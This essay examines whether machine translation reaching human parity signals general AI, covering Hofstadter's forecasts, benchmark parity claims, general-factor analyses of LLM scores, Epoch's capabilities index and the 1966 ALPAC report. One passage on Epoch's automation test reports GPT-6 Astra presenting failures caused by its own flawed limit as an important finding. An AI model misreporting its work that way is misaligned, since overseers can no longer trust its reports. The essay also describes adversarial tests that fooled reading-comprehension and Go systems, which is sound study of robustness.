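People who hold the sceptical view are often accused of changing their standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. The writer Pamela McCorduck, whom Chollet quotes, observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, critics replied that it wasn't thinking. Douglas Hofstadter is a good case because he stated his expectations publicly over more than forty years and admitted when they were wrong.

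In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter in effect treated chess as AI-complete. He guessed that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat every human player. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and want to discuss poetry.

Deep Blue could play chess but could not discuss poetry. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after Garry Kasparov won his first match against the machine in February 1996, Davis pointed out that it could not even answer the question "What is checkmate?" It could only choose its next move, though it did that extraordinarily well. Davis thought that Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak, the sort of ability Hofstadter's book was about. An improved Deep Blue beat Kasparov the following year.

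Hofstadter changed his mind about chess before the rematch. *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times story about the 1996 match carried by the Spokesman-Review, quotes him as saying "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He said one could bypass deep thinking in chess, just as one can fly without flapping one's wings, but he still held that music and literature required it. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, replied that an aeroplane really does fly, even though it doesn't flap its wings. They disagreed about the word "thinking", but it hardly matters here who was right. An aeroplane really flies but can't build a nest, and a machine that really thinks about chess may likewise be unable to do other tasks.

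By January 2018, translation had taken the role that chess once had for Douglas Hofstadter. ArtsJournal's *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018) reproduces an essay he wrote for *The Atlantic*, in which he tested the service on his own sentences and on passages from books. One of his sentences described a couple with "his car and her car, his towels and her towels". French possessives agree with the thing owned, so a translator has to add words to keep the contrast between the owners. Google Translate produced *sa voiture et sa voiture*, which doesn't show who owns which car. In a passage from a Chinese memoir, it translated a man's name as "the book" and then as "the book of fear in the book".

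A friend asked Hofstadter whether a million or a billion times more data would fix this. He didn't think so, because the data only related words to other words, and the machine lacked ideas. He expected machines to translate admirably only once they were "as filled with ideas, emotions, and experiences as human beings are", which he believed was extremely far away. He added that this was at least what he fervently hoped, so his forecast was not a detached one.

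In the essay, he was right about the system he tested. His examples are clear errors, and he said he had not hunted for bad passages. But he was wrong to infer from that system's failures what more data could achieve, and to infer from that how far off general AI was.

Five years later he had given up much of this position. Kim, in *Doug Hofstadter*, a podcast interview from June 2023, has him describing goals he had thought unreachable "toppling" one after another: chess, Go, better and better translation, sensible answers to difficult questions, even poetry. He said that his "whole intellectual edifice" was collapsing. When words track the world coherently for long enough, he now argued, one has to grant that they have meaning, and then that there are ideas and some thinking behind them. He expected machines to overtake people soon, which might mean five years or twenty. He also mentioned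 that ChatGPT had recently offered him a proof that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd. (Take n = 1.)

The change was only partial, and less sudden than it looks. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a forum post with a transcript, notes that Hofstadter had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes him calling it "a deep mistake" to treat systems that know the world only through text as perfectly reliable authorities. That is compatible with the interview, since a system can think and still be unreliable.

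Hofstadter's theory of intelligence fared no better than his forecasts. Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, recalls that many readers took from *Gödel, Escher, Bach* the idea that self-reference was the secret of intelligence. Today's models outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are well-defined enough to judge, without anyone having had to build self-reference into them.

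Hofstadter was wrong about what single tasks showed, both when he thought mastering chess required general intelligence and when he took bad translation in 2018 as a sign that general intelligence was remote. A run of successes on many different tasks, increasingly by the same systems, finally changed his mind.

### Six declarations of parity

One person's errors are weak evidence, so the table covers six famous results outside translation. "What else" refers to what the system could do when its makers announced the result.

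| Task and year | Human baseline | Result | Did the claim hold up? | What else it could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Deep Blue, 1997) | Garry Kasparov, world champion | Machine won 3.5–2.5 | Yes, and later programs are far stronger | Nothing |
| Labelling photographs (ImageNet, 2015) | One trained person: 5.1% error | 4.94% error | No, better human baselines put parity around 2020 | Other image tasks, after retraining |
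| Transcribing phone calls (Switchboard, 2016) | Professional transcribers: 5.9% of words wrong | 5.8% | Doubtful, as IBM soon measured 5.1% for people | Nothing |
| Go (AlphaGo, 2016) | Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players | Machine won 4–1 | Yes | Nothing |
| Finding answers in a passage (SQuAD, 2018) | Online workers: 82.3% exact matches | 82.4% | Only on that measure and that kind of passage | Little without retraining |
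| Eight scored language tasks (SuperGLUE, 2021) | Mostly online workers: 89.8 on average | 90.3 on average | On the overall score, against a weak baseline | Other language tasks, after further training |

The year in which machines reached human parity on ImageNet depends on which person they are compared with. The contest asks for the right label out of 1,000 and allows five guesses. The 5.1% human error rate belongs to Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, who practised first and then labelled 1,500 pictures. Machines reached parity with him in 2015. A second person, who labelled fewer pictures, got about 12% wrong, and machines would have reached parity with that person in 2013. In 2020 Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues tested five trained people more carefully and found that only that year's models matched the best of them.

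Switchboard has the same problem. On a companion test of calls between friends and relatives, Microsoft put the human error rate at 11.3% and IBM put it at 6.8%. On SQuAD, machines in January 2018 beat humans on exact matches but trailed them, at about 88.6 to 91.2, on the looser measure that gives credit for overlapping words.

The two board games are the exceptions. The systems were compared with elite players, and the rules decide who wins, so there was little to dispute. These are the soundest claims in the table, but they came from two of its narrowest systems.

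### Shortcuts

Robin Jia and Percy Liang of Stanford showed in 2017 how a system can do well on SQuAD without much comprehension. They took passages from the test and added one sentence to each that resembled the question but didn't change the answer.

One passage says that John Elway had held the record as the oldest quarterback to play in a Super Bowl, having led his team to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. Asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a leading model correctly answered John Elway. Jia and Liang then added a sentence saying that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV, and the model changed its answer to Jeff Dean. It had apparently been picking a name surrounded by words like those in the question, a method that usually works on ordinary passages.

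Across sixteen published models, the average score on the looser measure fell from 75% to 36%. When Jia and Liang added ungrammatical strings of words, the average for the four models they tested fell to 7%. People's scores also fell with the added sentences, but only from about 93% to 80%. These results were known six months before the declarations of parity, which were based on the standard passages.

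Something similar has happened in Go. In 2022 researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go system stronger than any human. The program found a way of encircling stones that KataGo handled badly, and in 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, used this method to win 14 games out of 15. A professional would have seen the threat coming. KataGo did play ordinary games at a superhuman level, but its skill didn't extend to positions that had seldom come up in its training, much as Chollet would predict.

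### What pre-training changed

The last two rows of the table count against the sceptical view. In October 2018 Jacob Devlin and colleagues at Google released BERT. They first trained the network to predict hidden words in a large amount of ordinary text, a stage called pre-training. They then fine-tuned it, training it a little further on examples of a particular task. With one small output layer added for each task, the same pre-trained network set records on eleven language tasks. On SQuAD it beat the human score on both measures, by 87.4 to 82.3 on exact matches and 93.2 to 91.2 on the looser one. The SuperGLUE result of 2021 came from Microsoft's DeBERTa, a larger network of the same family.

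Chollet had written that general abilities make it possible to solve chess "by going from the general to the specific", and that there is no clear path in the other direction. Pre-training also goes from the general to the specific. Its developers started with a fairly broad model and specialised it for tasks such as reading comprehension, so a good score on SQuAD was partly a by-product of a method that worked on many tasks.

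Pre-trained models still relied on shortcuts. In 2019 Tom McCoy and colleagues tested a fine-tuned BERT on whether one sentence follows from another. It tended to predict yes whenever the two shared their words, so it would classify "The doctor paid the actor" as following from "The doctor was paid by the actor". Fine-tuned models were also not general in any strong sense, because developers had to fine-tune a separate copy for each task. A sceptic in 2021 could fairly say that DeBERTa's SuperGLUE score did not show general intelligence.

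The sceptic would have been wrong to add that the result had no bearing on when general systems would come. ChatGPT appeared less than two years later and was also a pre-trained network with further training. This shared method makes the result relevant, as it did with Microsoft's translator. The short interval alone proves nothing, since everything else that happened in 2021 also came shortly before ChatGPT.

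Methods behind the earlier results also proved useful for other tasks. Later in 2015, the Microsoft group behind the ImageNet result built a much deeper network using shortcut connections that carry information past a layer unchanged, and nearly every LLM now has them. AlphaGo never learned to do anything but play Go, and Chollet noted in 2019 that neither it nor its successor AlphaZero had found an application outside board games. But in 2022 DeepMind adapted AlphaZero's method to search for faster ways of multiplying matrices.

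For decades, anyone who assumed that a successful AI program could do only one thing was almost always right. *Generative AI vs. AGI* observes that until very recently every AI system in practical use was so clearly narrow that no serious researcher claimed otherwise. The assumption held because developers built programs for one task at a time, and it became unreliable when they stopped doing so.

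Developers still get skill from training data, which Chollet calls "buying" it. In 2018, Microsoft trained a system on pairs of Chinese and English sentences, and it learned one skill, translation. LLMs are trained on text of every kind and learn to translate, summarise, program and do much else. An LLM's success at translation could therefore be evidence about its other abilities, provided that models that learn to translate better also tend to learn the other skills better.

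## The view that different abilities rise together

Children who do well in one school subject tend to do well in others. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that every test draws partly on one general ability and partly on something specific to that test. If so, a single mark is an imprecise measure of general ability. A bright child may do badly in French because of a poor memory for vocabulary, but marks in several subjects together give a fair idea of the child's general ability.

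If AI systems are similar, parity in translation is evidence of other abilities too, though it doesn't prove general capability. How much it indicates about them depends on how closely they correlate with translation ability in systems of the same kind. A LessWrong post, *a benchmark is a sensor*, gives the example of SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test that is very sensitive to a model's programming ability and somewhat sensitive to its mathematical ability. A translation test may likewise partly measure abilities that have little to do with languages.

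### How to find a general factor

Suppose four LLMs take three tests, with these invented scores out of 100.

| Model | Mathematics | Translation | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 | 30 |
| B | 30 | 80 | 40 |
| C | 40 | 70 | 60 |
| D | 50 | 90 | 50 |

The translation test is easier than the others, so the scores need a common scale. For each test, one subtracts the average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The translation average is 75 and the standard deviation is 11.2, so D's 90 becomes +1.34 and A's 60 becomes −1.34.

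The next step is to calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise together in perfect proportion, and 0 means there is no such relationship. Here mathematics correlates at 0.8 with both translation and programming, while translation and programming correlate at 0.4 with each other.

The last step is to find the weighted sum of the three standardised scores that varies most between models, with the squares of the weights adding up to one. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component. In this table the weights are 0.64 for mathematics and 0.54 for each of the other two. Model D's value is 1.83, C's is 0.77, B's is −0.29 and A's is −2.32, and the variance of these four numbers is 2.35. Each standardised test has a variance of 1, so the total is 3 and the component accounts for 2.35 ÷ 3, or 78%, of the variation.

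That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because even three completely unrelated tests would give a first component with a third of the variation, and with only four models chance alone can push the share much higher. Analysts therefore often run the same calculation on random numbers and keep only the components that are clearly larger than the random ones, a check called parallel analysis. The positive weights also prove little, because the weights are always all positive when all the correlations are positive. Many studies instead use factor analysis, which estimates a hidden variable from only the variation that the tests share, so percentages from different studies are not strictly comparable.

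### What researchers found in language models

Ryan Burnell and colleagues made an early attempt to test this view in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), using the scores of 29 LLMs on HELM, a collection of language tests from Stanford. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the average correlation between tasks was a moderate 0.56, and they found three factors instead of one: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting text). But comprehension, the largest factor, still correlated with the other two, at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling.

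David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a stronger general factor in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). It accounted for 65.6% of the variance in 591 models' scores on 12 tests, and its correlation with the tests averaged 0.81. But a single factor fitted the data poorly, so they had to add a narrower one covering knowledge, reading and writing.

The *ADELE technical blog* cites this disagreement over the number of factors as a sign that researchers have not yet met the conditions for such an analysis, including a set of tests broad enough to cover most relevant abilities. But the disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because when three factors rise and fall together, researchers can describe the same data as three related abilities or as one general ability with some specialities.

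Yangjun Ruan and colleagues studied 77 models from 21 families in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). A family is a set of models of different sizes that a developer builds in the same way. The researchers left out models with further training after pre-training, and all the models they used are now old. The first component, which they labelled general capability, was close to an overall average. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming. They found that families differ in how efficiently they turn computing power into capability, but that the resulting capabilities vary along only a few dimensions.

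Later analyses have found much the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks. In *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024), one component explains 75% of the variance across eight tests in Danish. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that the first component explains 90% of the variance for 19 models on five benchmarks, and the second only 7%. But it also found almost no correlation (0.04) between HumanEval, which tests programming, and MMLU-Pro, which tests difficult general knowledge, so two abilities can be nearly unrelated even when the first component is very large.

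These percentages partly reflect the choice of tests. Developers and researchers prefer questions with definite answers that a program can mark, and a model that does well on one set of such questions is likely to do well on another. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the agreement between benchmark scores as a weakness of current benchmarks, because many of them measure the same thing.

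The five benchmarks behind the 90% figure cover general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, but not translation. A large general factor in these results makes it plausible that translation ability rises with the others, but doesn't show that it does.

### How much one score tells us

The research organisation Epoch AI compares how more than a dozen benchmarks rank AI models. Its *benchmark correlations* page gives a median correlation of 0.73. Correlations between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and programming, are nearly as high as those between benchmarks in the same category.

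A correlation of 0.73 is high, but predictions based on it can still be far off. If translation and another skill had this correlation, and a model scored one standard deviation above average in translation, the best guess for its score on the other skill would be 0.73 standard deviations above average. The range of likely scores around that guess would still be about two-thirds as wide as it would be without the translation score.

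The correlation between abilities is probably weaker among leading models. Epoch AI notes that correlations are higher when the models come from a wide range of dates. Its data on one measure run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two correctly. Models released within a few months of each other are more likely to rank differently on different tests. Parity claims usually concern the best current models, for which a single score is least informative about other abilities.

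### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one score is a noisy measure, averaging many should help. But models rarely take the same tests. Developers stop using easy benchmarks once models score nearly 100% on them, and there is little to learn from giving an old model a test on which it will score zero.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solve this by estimating the capability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks at the same time. Their equation for the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is:

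score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. A computer adjusts all the values until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

The analysis used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible pairings were missing. Models that took more than one benchmark help make up for this. If one model took both an easy and a hard benchmark, its two scores show how much harder the second is, so we can compare models that took only one of them.

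Ho and colleagues anchored the scale to WinoGrande, a large collection of pronoun puzzles in the style of the Winograd schemas, by setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale GPT-4, from March 2023, has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The equation predicts scores of about 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5 on WinoGrande. On a benchmark with the same slope but a difficulty of 2.65, it would predict 26% and 50%, a much wider gap.

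The same reasoning limits what we can learn from a translation test that machines have nearly mastered. If most systems get close to the highest score raters ever give, the test hardly distinguishes them, and further gains in general ability will not show up in the scores.

The published Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is rescaled for convenience so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. That month, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) described a new way of fitting the index that gives better-justified estimates of its uncertainty.

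The index alone is not evidence of a general factor, because its equation gives each model only one capability score. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot cleanly capture what a model can do. Better evidence is that the score predicts "time horizons", which measure how long a task can take people before models start failing at it too often. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest, where the score accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale). The median for a single benchmark was 62%, and two benchmarks, SWE-Bench Verified and LiveBench, predicted time horizons less accurately than guessing the average.

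We would expect this agreement if each benchmark were a noisy measure of a shared ability. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmarks depend substantially on the models people build them for, so two measures may also move together because they share the same distortion. It adds that the distances on the index come from modelling assumptions, as they do with IQ. A ten-point gain need not represent the same improvement everywhere on the scale.

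### One ability or many investments

Burnham, in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, gives two possible explanations for why one dimension captures so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves them all. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but scores still rise together because customers want models that do many things and developers fund work on all of them.

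Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, so finding a general factor is not enough to show which one we live in. Burnham therefore examined the variance that remains after the first component. In the index's data, restricted to benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, the first component accounted for about half of the variance. The second was only borderline significant, but it had a recognisable pattern. Models that scored high on it were good at tasks that involve operating computers or working in several steps, and bad at video, visual puzzles and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

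Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, but this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnham takes this as a little evidence for the contingent world. He gives more weight to developers' heavy investment in specialised training data, which they would hardly need if a gain in one area spread freely to all the others.

Models still have specialities. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives OpenAI's model an overall index of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 an index of 164. On software alone, OpenAI's model scores 164 and Anthropic's scores 167.

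In the deep world, an LLM that translates better has probably become better at reasoning about contracts too. In the contingent world, better translation may only mean that its developer bought more translation data. Translation ability would still predict other abilities as long as developers improved everything at once, but the prediction would fail for a developer that cared mostly about translation.

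A model can get better at translation while getting worse at other tasks. Ricardo Rei and colleagues, who build translation models at the company Unbabel, noted in 2025 that fine-tuning an LLM for translation often weakens general abilities such as following instructions. They developed a training method to avoid that loss.

### From translation to general language models

The history of LLMs gives two better reasons to connect translation with the rest of AI. One is that methods developed for one task spread to others. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the Transformer and tested it mainly on translation.

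Earlier translation networks generally read a sentence one word after another, keeping a running summary. A Transformer relates each word directly to the others. For each word, it calculates how relevant each of the others is, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and mixes in information from the other words in those proportions. When it processes "pen" in "The box was in the pen", it can give "box" a large weight. The network repeats this weighting and mixing through several layers. Because it can process all the words of a training sentence at once, it makes much better use of chips that do many calculations in parallel.

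Vaswani and colleagues trained the Transformer on 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences. It scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human one. That was over two points better than any earlier system, and training took less computation. The same design also did well at analysing the grammar of English sentences. Vaswani and colleagues did not claim parity with human translators. The reduced computation and the success on a second task were better clues to what came later than the quality of the German.

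OpenAI then took the half of the Transformer that writes the translation and trained it to continue text. This led to the other connection: translation appeared in models that nobody had trained to translate. For GPT-2, in 2019, OpenAI's researchers had removed web pages in other languages from the training text, and a language detector found only about 10 megabytes of French in the remaining 40 gigabytes. Yet when they showed GPT-2 a few English sentences with French equivalents and then a new sentence, it attempted a translation. The results were poor. GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU into French and 11.5 into English, where the best system that had learned without paired sentences scored 33.5. Still, the researchers were surprised that it worked at all. GPT-2 had apparently picked up some French from English pages that quoted a phrase and explained it.

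GPT-3 followed in 2020, with about 7% of its training text in languages other than English. Given some examples, it reached 32.6 BLEU from English into French. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI trained eight versions, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Translation improved steadily with size in all six directions they tested, and so did the average score on a wide range of other tasks.

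Those eight models shared the same training text and differed mainly in size, so their results are good evidence that translation can improve alongside other abilities because of a common cause. This makes sense, because a network that predicts text of every kind gets better at all of it as it grows, and some of that text involves translation. Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor fits this explanation, since it correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's parameter count.

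### Two systems with the same translation score

A dedicated translation network does not share that cause. If one were added to the invented table, it might score 90 in translation, the same as model D, but it would score 0 in mathematics and programming because it cannot attempt them. Judging by the four LLMs, one would expect a system with 90 in translation to score about 47 in mathematics and 51 in programming. Adding the network to the table would also lower the correlation between translation and mathematics from 0.8 to −0.02, and the correlation between translation and programming from 0.4 to −0.28.

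The LLMs' translation scores are still as good evidence of their mathematical ability as before, provided one knows that they are LLMs. If one doesn't know whether a system is an LLM, its translation score is nearly useless as evidence of anything else.

Real systems have shown the same contrast. The best dedicated system that GPT-3's developers cited for English to French scored 45.6 BLEU, 13 points above GPT-3, but it could not write an essay or do arithmetic. In 2023 Wenhao Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-4 did better than NLLB, Meta's network for translating between 200 languages, in only about 41% of the directions they compared. Ranking these systems by translation alone would often have put the narrower one first. Conversely, Epoch AI warns that its index may give a highly specialised model a low score even if the model is very capable in its own field.

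The usual correlations also fail for people. *a four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index with human* points out that most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models have shown the opposite pattern. No single index can rank people and models correctly on both tests, so the post uses four scales.

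The general factor describes how existing models differ from one another, so a forecast of AGI based on benchmarks can't assume that a future system with a different design will have the same profile of abilities. Even for an LLM, matching human performance on one test does not imply matching it on another.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI also gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and judged the results by the standards it applies to its employees (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

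Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back every piece of work, and the requirements the models missed may be the hard ones, so the average doesn't mean that they were 65% of the way to replacing anyone. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of responses that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. But Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Hong and colleagues had dropped that task.

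*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on newer models. Again, none of the six met the employee standard, including the two at the top of the index.

The failure to match employees is evidence against treating a record index score as a sign that a model can do a person's job, though Epoch tested only a few tasks at one organisation. The result is still consistent with a general factor, which describes how models compare with each other rather than with people.

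Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as programming and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that required judgement. Translation is mostly a clearly defined task, since the translator receives a text and has to produce its equivalent. Even for an LLM, then, parity in translation probably predicts performance on other clearly defined tasks better than it predicts the ability to decide what research to do.

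### Three questions that divide the views

Much of the disagreement about what parity in translation shows comes down to three questions.

When a narrow system matches humans on a test, defenders of the AI-complete view can reply that the test was too easy. But if they can say this without evidence about the test, no result could count against their view.

A machine cannot reach human parity in translation without broad ability if translation is AI-complete in the relevant sense, but it can if enough training data can produce skill at any one task. Those who think abilities rise together can accept that a dedicated translation network might reach parity without broad ability, and still expect an LLM at parity to be good at many other things. A single clear case of a narrow system at parity would show that broad ability isn't required, so parity alone could not prove generality.

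Parity in translation is useful to a forecaster only if it comes before broad ability, and by a reasonably predictable interval. This makes the AI-complete view less useful for forecasting than it seems, because if only a general system can translate as well as people, parity cannot give advance warning of general systems. If abilities rise together, the order depends on how difficult parity in translation is compared with other work, much as benchmarks differ in difficulty in Epoch's equation. If skill depends mainly on training data, there may be no fixed order, since a company could reach parity decades early or late depending on when it chose to pay for the data.

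## How the ALPAC report judged machine translation in 1966

Early machine translation research in the United States depended on government funding, which in turn depended on how officials interpreted the first results. A demonstration in 1954 raised hopes and helped bring in a decade of funding. The 1966 ALPAC report helped end that funding, and many people took the report to mean that machines would never translate well.

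### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

Léon Dostert, who ran the Institute of Languages and Linguistics at Georgetown University, went to the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic. He left convinced that the field needed a practical demonstration, and IBM agreed to help him build one. On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian entered Russian sentences and a computer printed English translations. The New York Times reported it on its front page the next morning.

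*The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes a program with six rules and a vocabulary of 250 items, counting word stems and endings separately. Each item had at most two English translations, and the program chose between them by checking a code on a neighbouring item. For instance, it translated the stem *ugl-* as "angle" before the ending *-a* and as "coal" before *-ya*. Other rules swapped two neighbouring words or left one out.

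Most of the sixty or so sentences were about chemistry and followed a few patterns. Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* lists "They prepare TNT out of coal" and "TNT is prepared out of coal", for example. There were no questions, negatives or subordinate clauses. Reporters preferred the remaining sentences, which were more varied, such as "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning", but the team had written dictionary entries and codes specifically to translate them correctly.

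Dostert called the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk", after the Wright brothers' first flights, and said that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one. But he forecast that in "five, perhaps three, years" machines might be translating important kinds of text in several languages. Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported his estimate that translating scientific and technical literature in general might take as many as a hundred rules.

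That estimate was based on little evidence. The team had picked sixty sentences that needed only six rules, so the demonstration didn't show how many rules an ordinary chemistry paper would need. The Georgetown researchers soon realized this. When a large grant arrived in June 1956, they studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it. The money came from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) through the National Science Foundation, apparently because Soviet researchers had started similar work.

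### What the committee set out to judge

The CIA, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense had funded machine translation research for about a decade when they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The academy's Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, first met in April 1964. Two of its members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation and lost faith in its progress. Oettinger had also largely agreed with Bar-Hillel's argument about the pen.

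ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) says an agency might fund machine translation research because it is good science relevant to the agency's mission, or because it promises to cut costs or meet a practical need soon. The committee decided that most of the funding had been for practical reasons and judged the research on that basis. It therefore spent much of its time on whether the government needed machine translation, and comparatively little on whether machines could ever do it.

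ALPAC found no shortage of human translators. About 500 were looking for work through the government employment service in Washington, which had no requests for full-time translators. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that sent documents to specialists at home, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. Studies suggested that scientists could learn to read Russian papers in their own fields in 200 hours or less. The committee concluded that there was "no emergency in the field of translation", and it was puzzled that anyone would spend so much on mechanising an industry with fewer than 5,000 workers.

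The ALPAC report then compared the costs of translating Russian into English. The machine figures came from the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, which ran the main working system and employed people to correct its output.

| Method | Cost per 1,000 Russian words | ALPAC's view of the quality |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's own translators | $40 | Good |
| Outside contractors | $33 | Fair to good |
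| JPRS | $21.60 | Fair |
| Machine, with human correction | $36 | Fair |
| Machine, uncorrected | $7.63 | Unsatisfactory |

On these figures, corrected machine translation cost about two-thirds more than JPRS and slightly less than the Air Force's own translators, although the $36 leaves out overheads and the cost of the equipment. Histories often say instead that ALPAC found machine translation to be twice as expensive as human translation. The average machine-translated document took 109 days, mostly because of correction and production, while JPRS promised 50 pages in 15 days.

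### Carroll's experiment

The government had no reliable way to measure translation quality, so committee member John Carroll, a Harvard psychologist, designed one. He took four passages from a Russian book called *Machine and Thought* and selected 36 sentences at random from each. Each sentence had six English translations, three by people and three by machines.

Eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian rated the sentences, and so did eighteen English speakers who read scientific Russian well. Each person rated all 144 sentences but saw only one version of each, in random order, without being told which were by machines. They used two scales:

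- **Intelligibility** ran from 1, for a hopelessly unintelligible sentence, to 9, for one that reads like ordinary text.
- **Informativeness** measured fidelity indirectly. After reading the translation, the rater saw the original (or, for the undergraduates, a careful English version of it) and judged how much it added. The scale ran from 0 to 9, and a high score meant a bad translation, because the reader had missed or misunderstood a lot.

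The undergraduates gave the three human translations average intelligibility scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the three machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea only after considerable study. The informativeness scores and the time people took to read each sentence ranked the six translations in almost exactly the same order.

This test was well designed, and it left no doubt that the machines translated worse than humans. It also showed that human translations varied in quality. One human version, a quick dictation, did about as well as the carefully prepared published one, while another quick version did significantly worse than both. Some individual machine sentences scored higher than some human ones. Carroll pointed out that researchers could use the same scales to track machines' progress toward the level of human translators.

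### Readers and correctors

ALPAC also cited a study by the American Institutes for Research, which tested how well people understood translated Russian documents. In physics, readers of uncorrected machine output read 21% more slowly than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Correcting the output narrowed these gaps to 11% and 13%. In the earth sciences, correction made little difference to comprehension, which was 25% lower without it and 23% lower with it.

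Uncorrected output was so cheap that it might still have been worth using. To find out, the committee compared the money saved on translation with the cost of the extra time people would spend reading:

saving = C_H − C_M − W × N × (T_M − T_H)

C_H and C_M are the costs of human and machine translation per 1,000 words, W is a reader's hourly pay, N is the number of readers, and T_M and T_H are the hours each reader needs for 1,000 words of machine and human translation. ALPAC used JPRS's price of $21.60 for human translation, $7.63 for machine translation and pay of $10 an hour. It assumed reading times of 0.08 hours for human translation and 0.16 for machine translation, because Carroll's raters had taken about twice as long on machine-translated sentences. Machine translation saved $13.17 per 1,000 words with one reader but lost 43 cents with 18, and one agency routinely distributed 175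 copies.

The result depends heavily on the reading times. If people read machine output only 21% more slowly, as in the other study, machine translation would have stayed cheaper up to somewhere between 65 and 85 readers. ALPAC also assumed that someone read every copy, although it complained elsewhere about translations that nobody read. On the other hand, the equation leaves out the cost of misunderstanding, and a reader who misunderstands a physics paper may lose far more than a few minutes.

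In another test, 23 translators translated one passage from scratch and corrected a machine translation of another. Their average speed was the same for both, 8.7 words a minute. The four fastest slowed from 16.3 words a minute to 10.4 when correcting, and the four slowest sped up from 5.3 to 8.5. Some of this change is probably chance, since people who do unusually well or badly on one passage tend to be closer to average on the next. Eight of the 23 found correcting harder than translating, eight found it easier, and most of the rest saw no difference.

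Hutchins (1996) objects in *ALPAC* that the committee played down these mixed results. The committee quoted at length, in its main text, a physicist who had spent as much time correcting a machine's output as translating would have taken. The criticism is fair, but even on a neutral reading the test gave the government no reason to expect savings.

### The verdict and the recommendations

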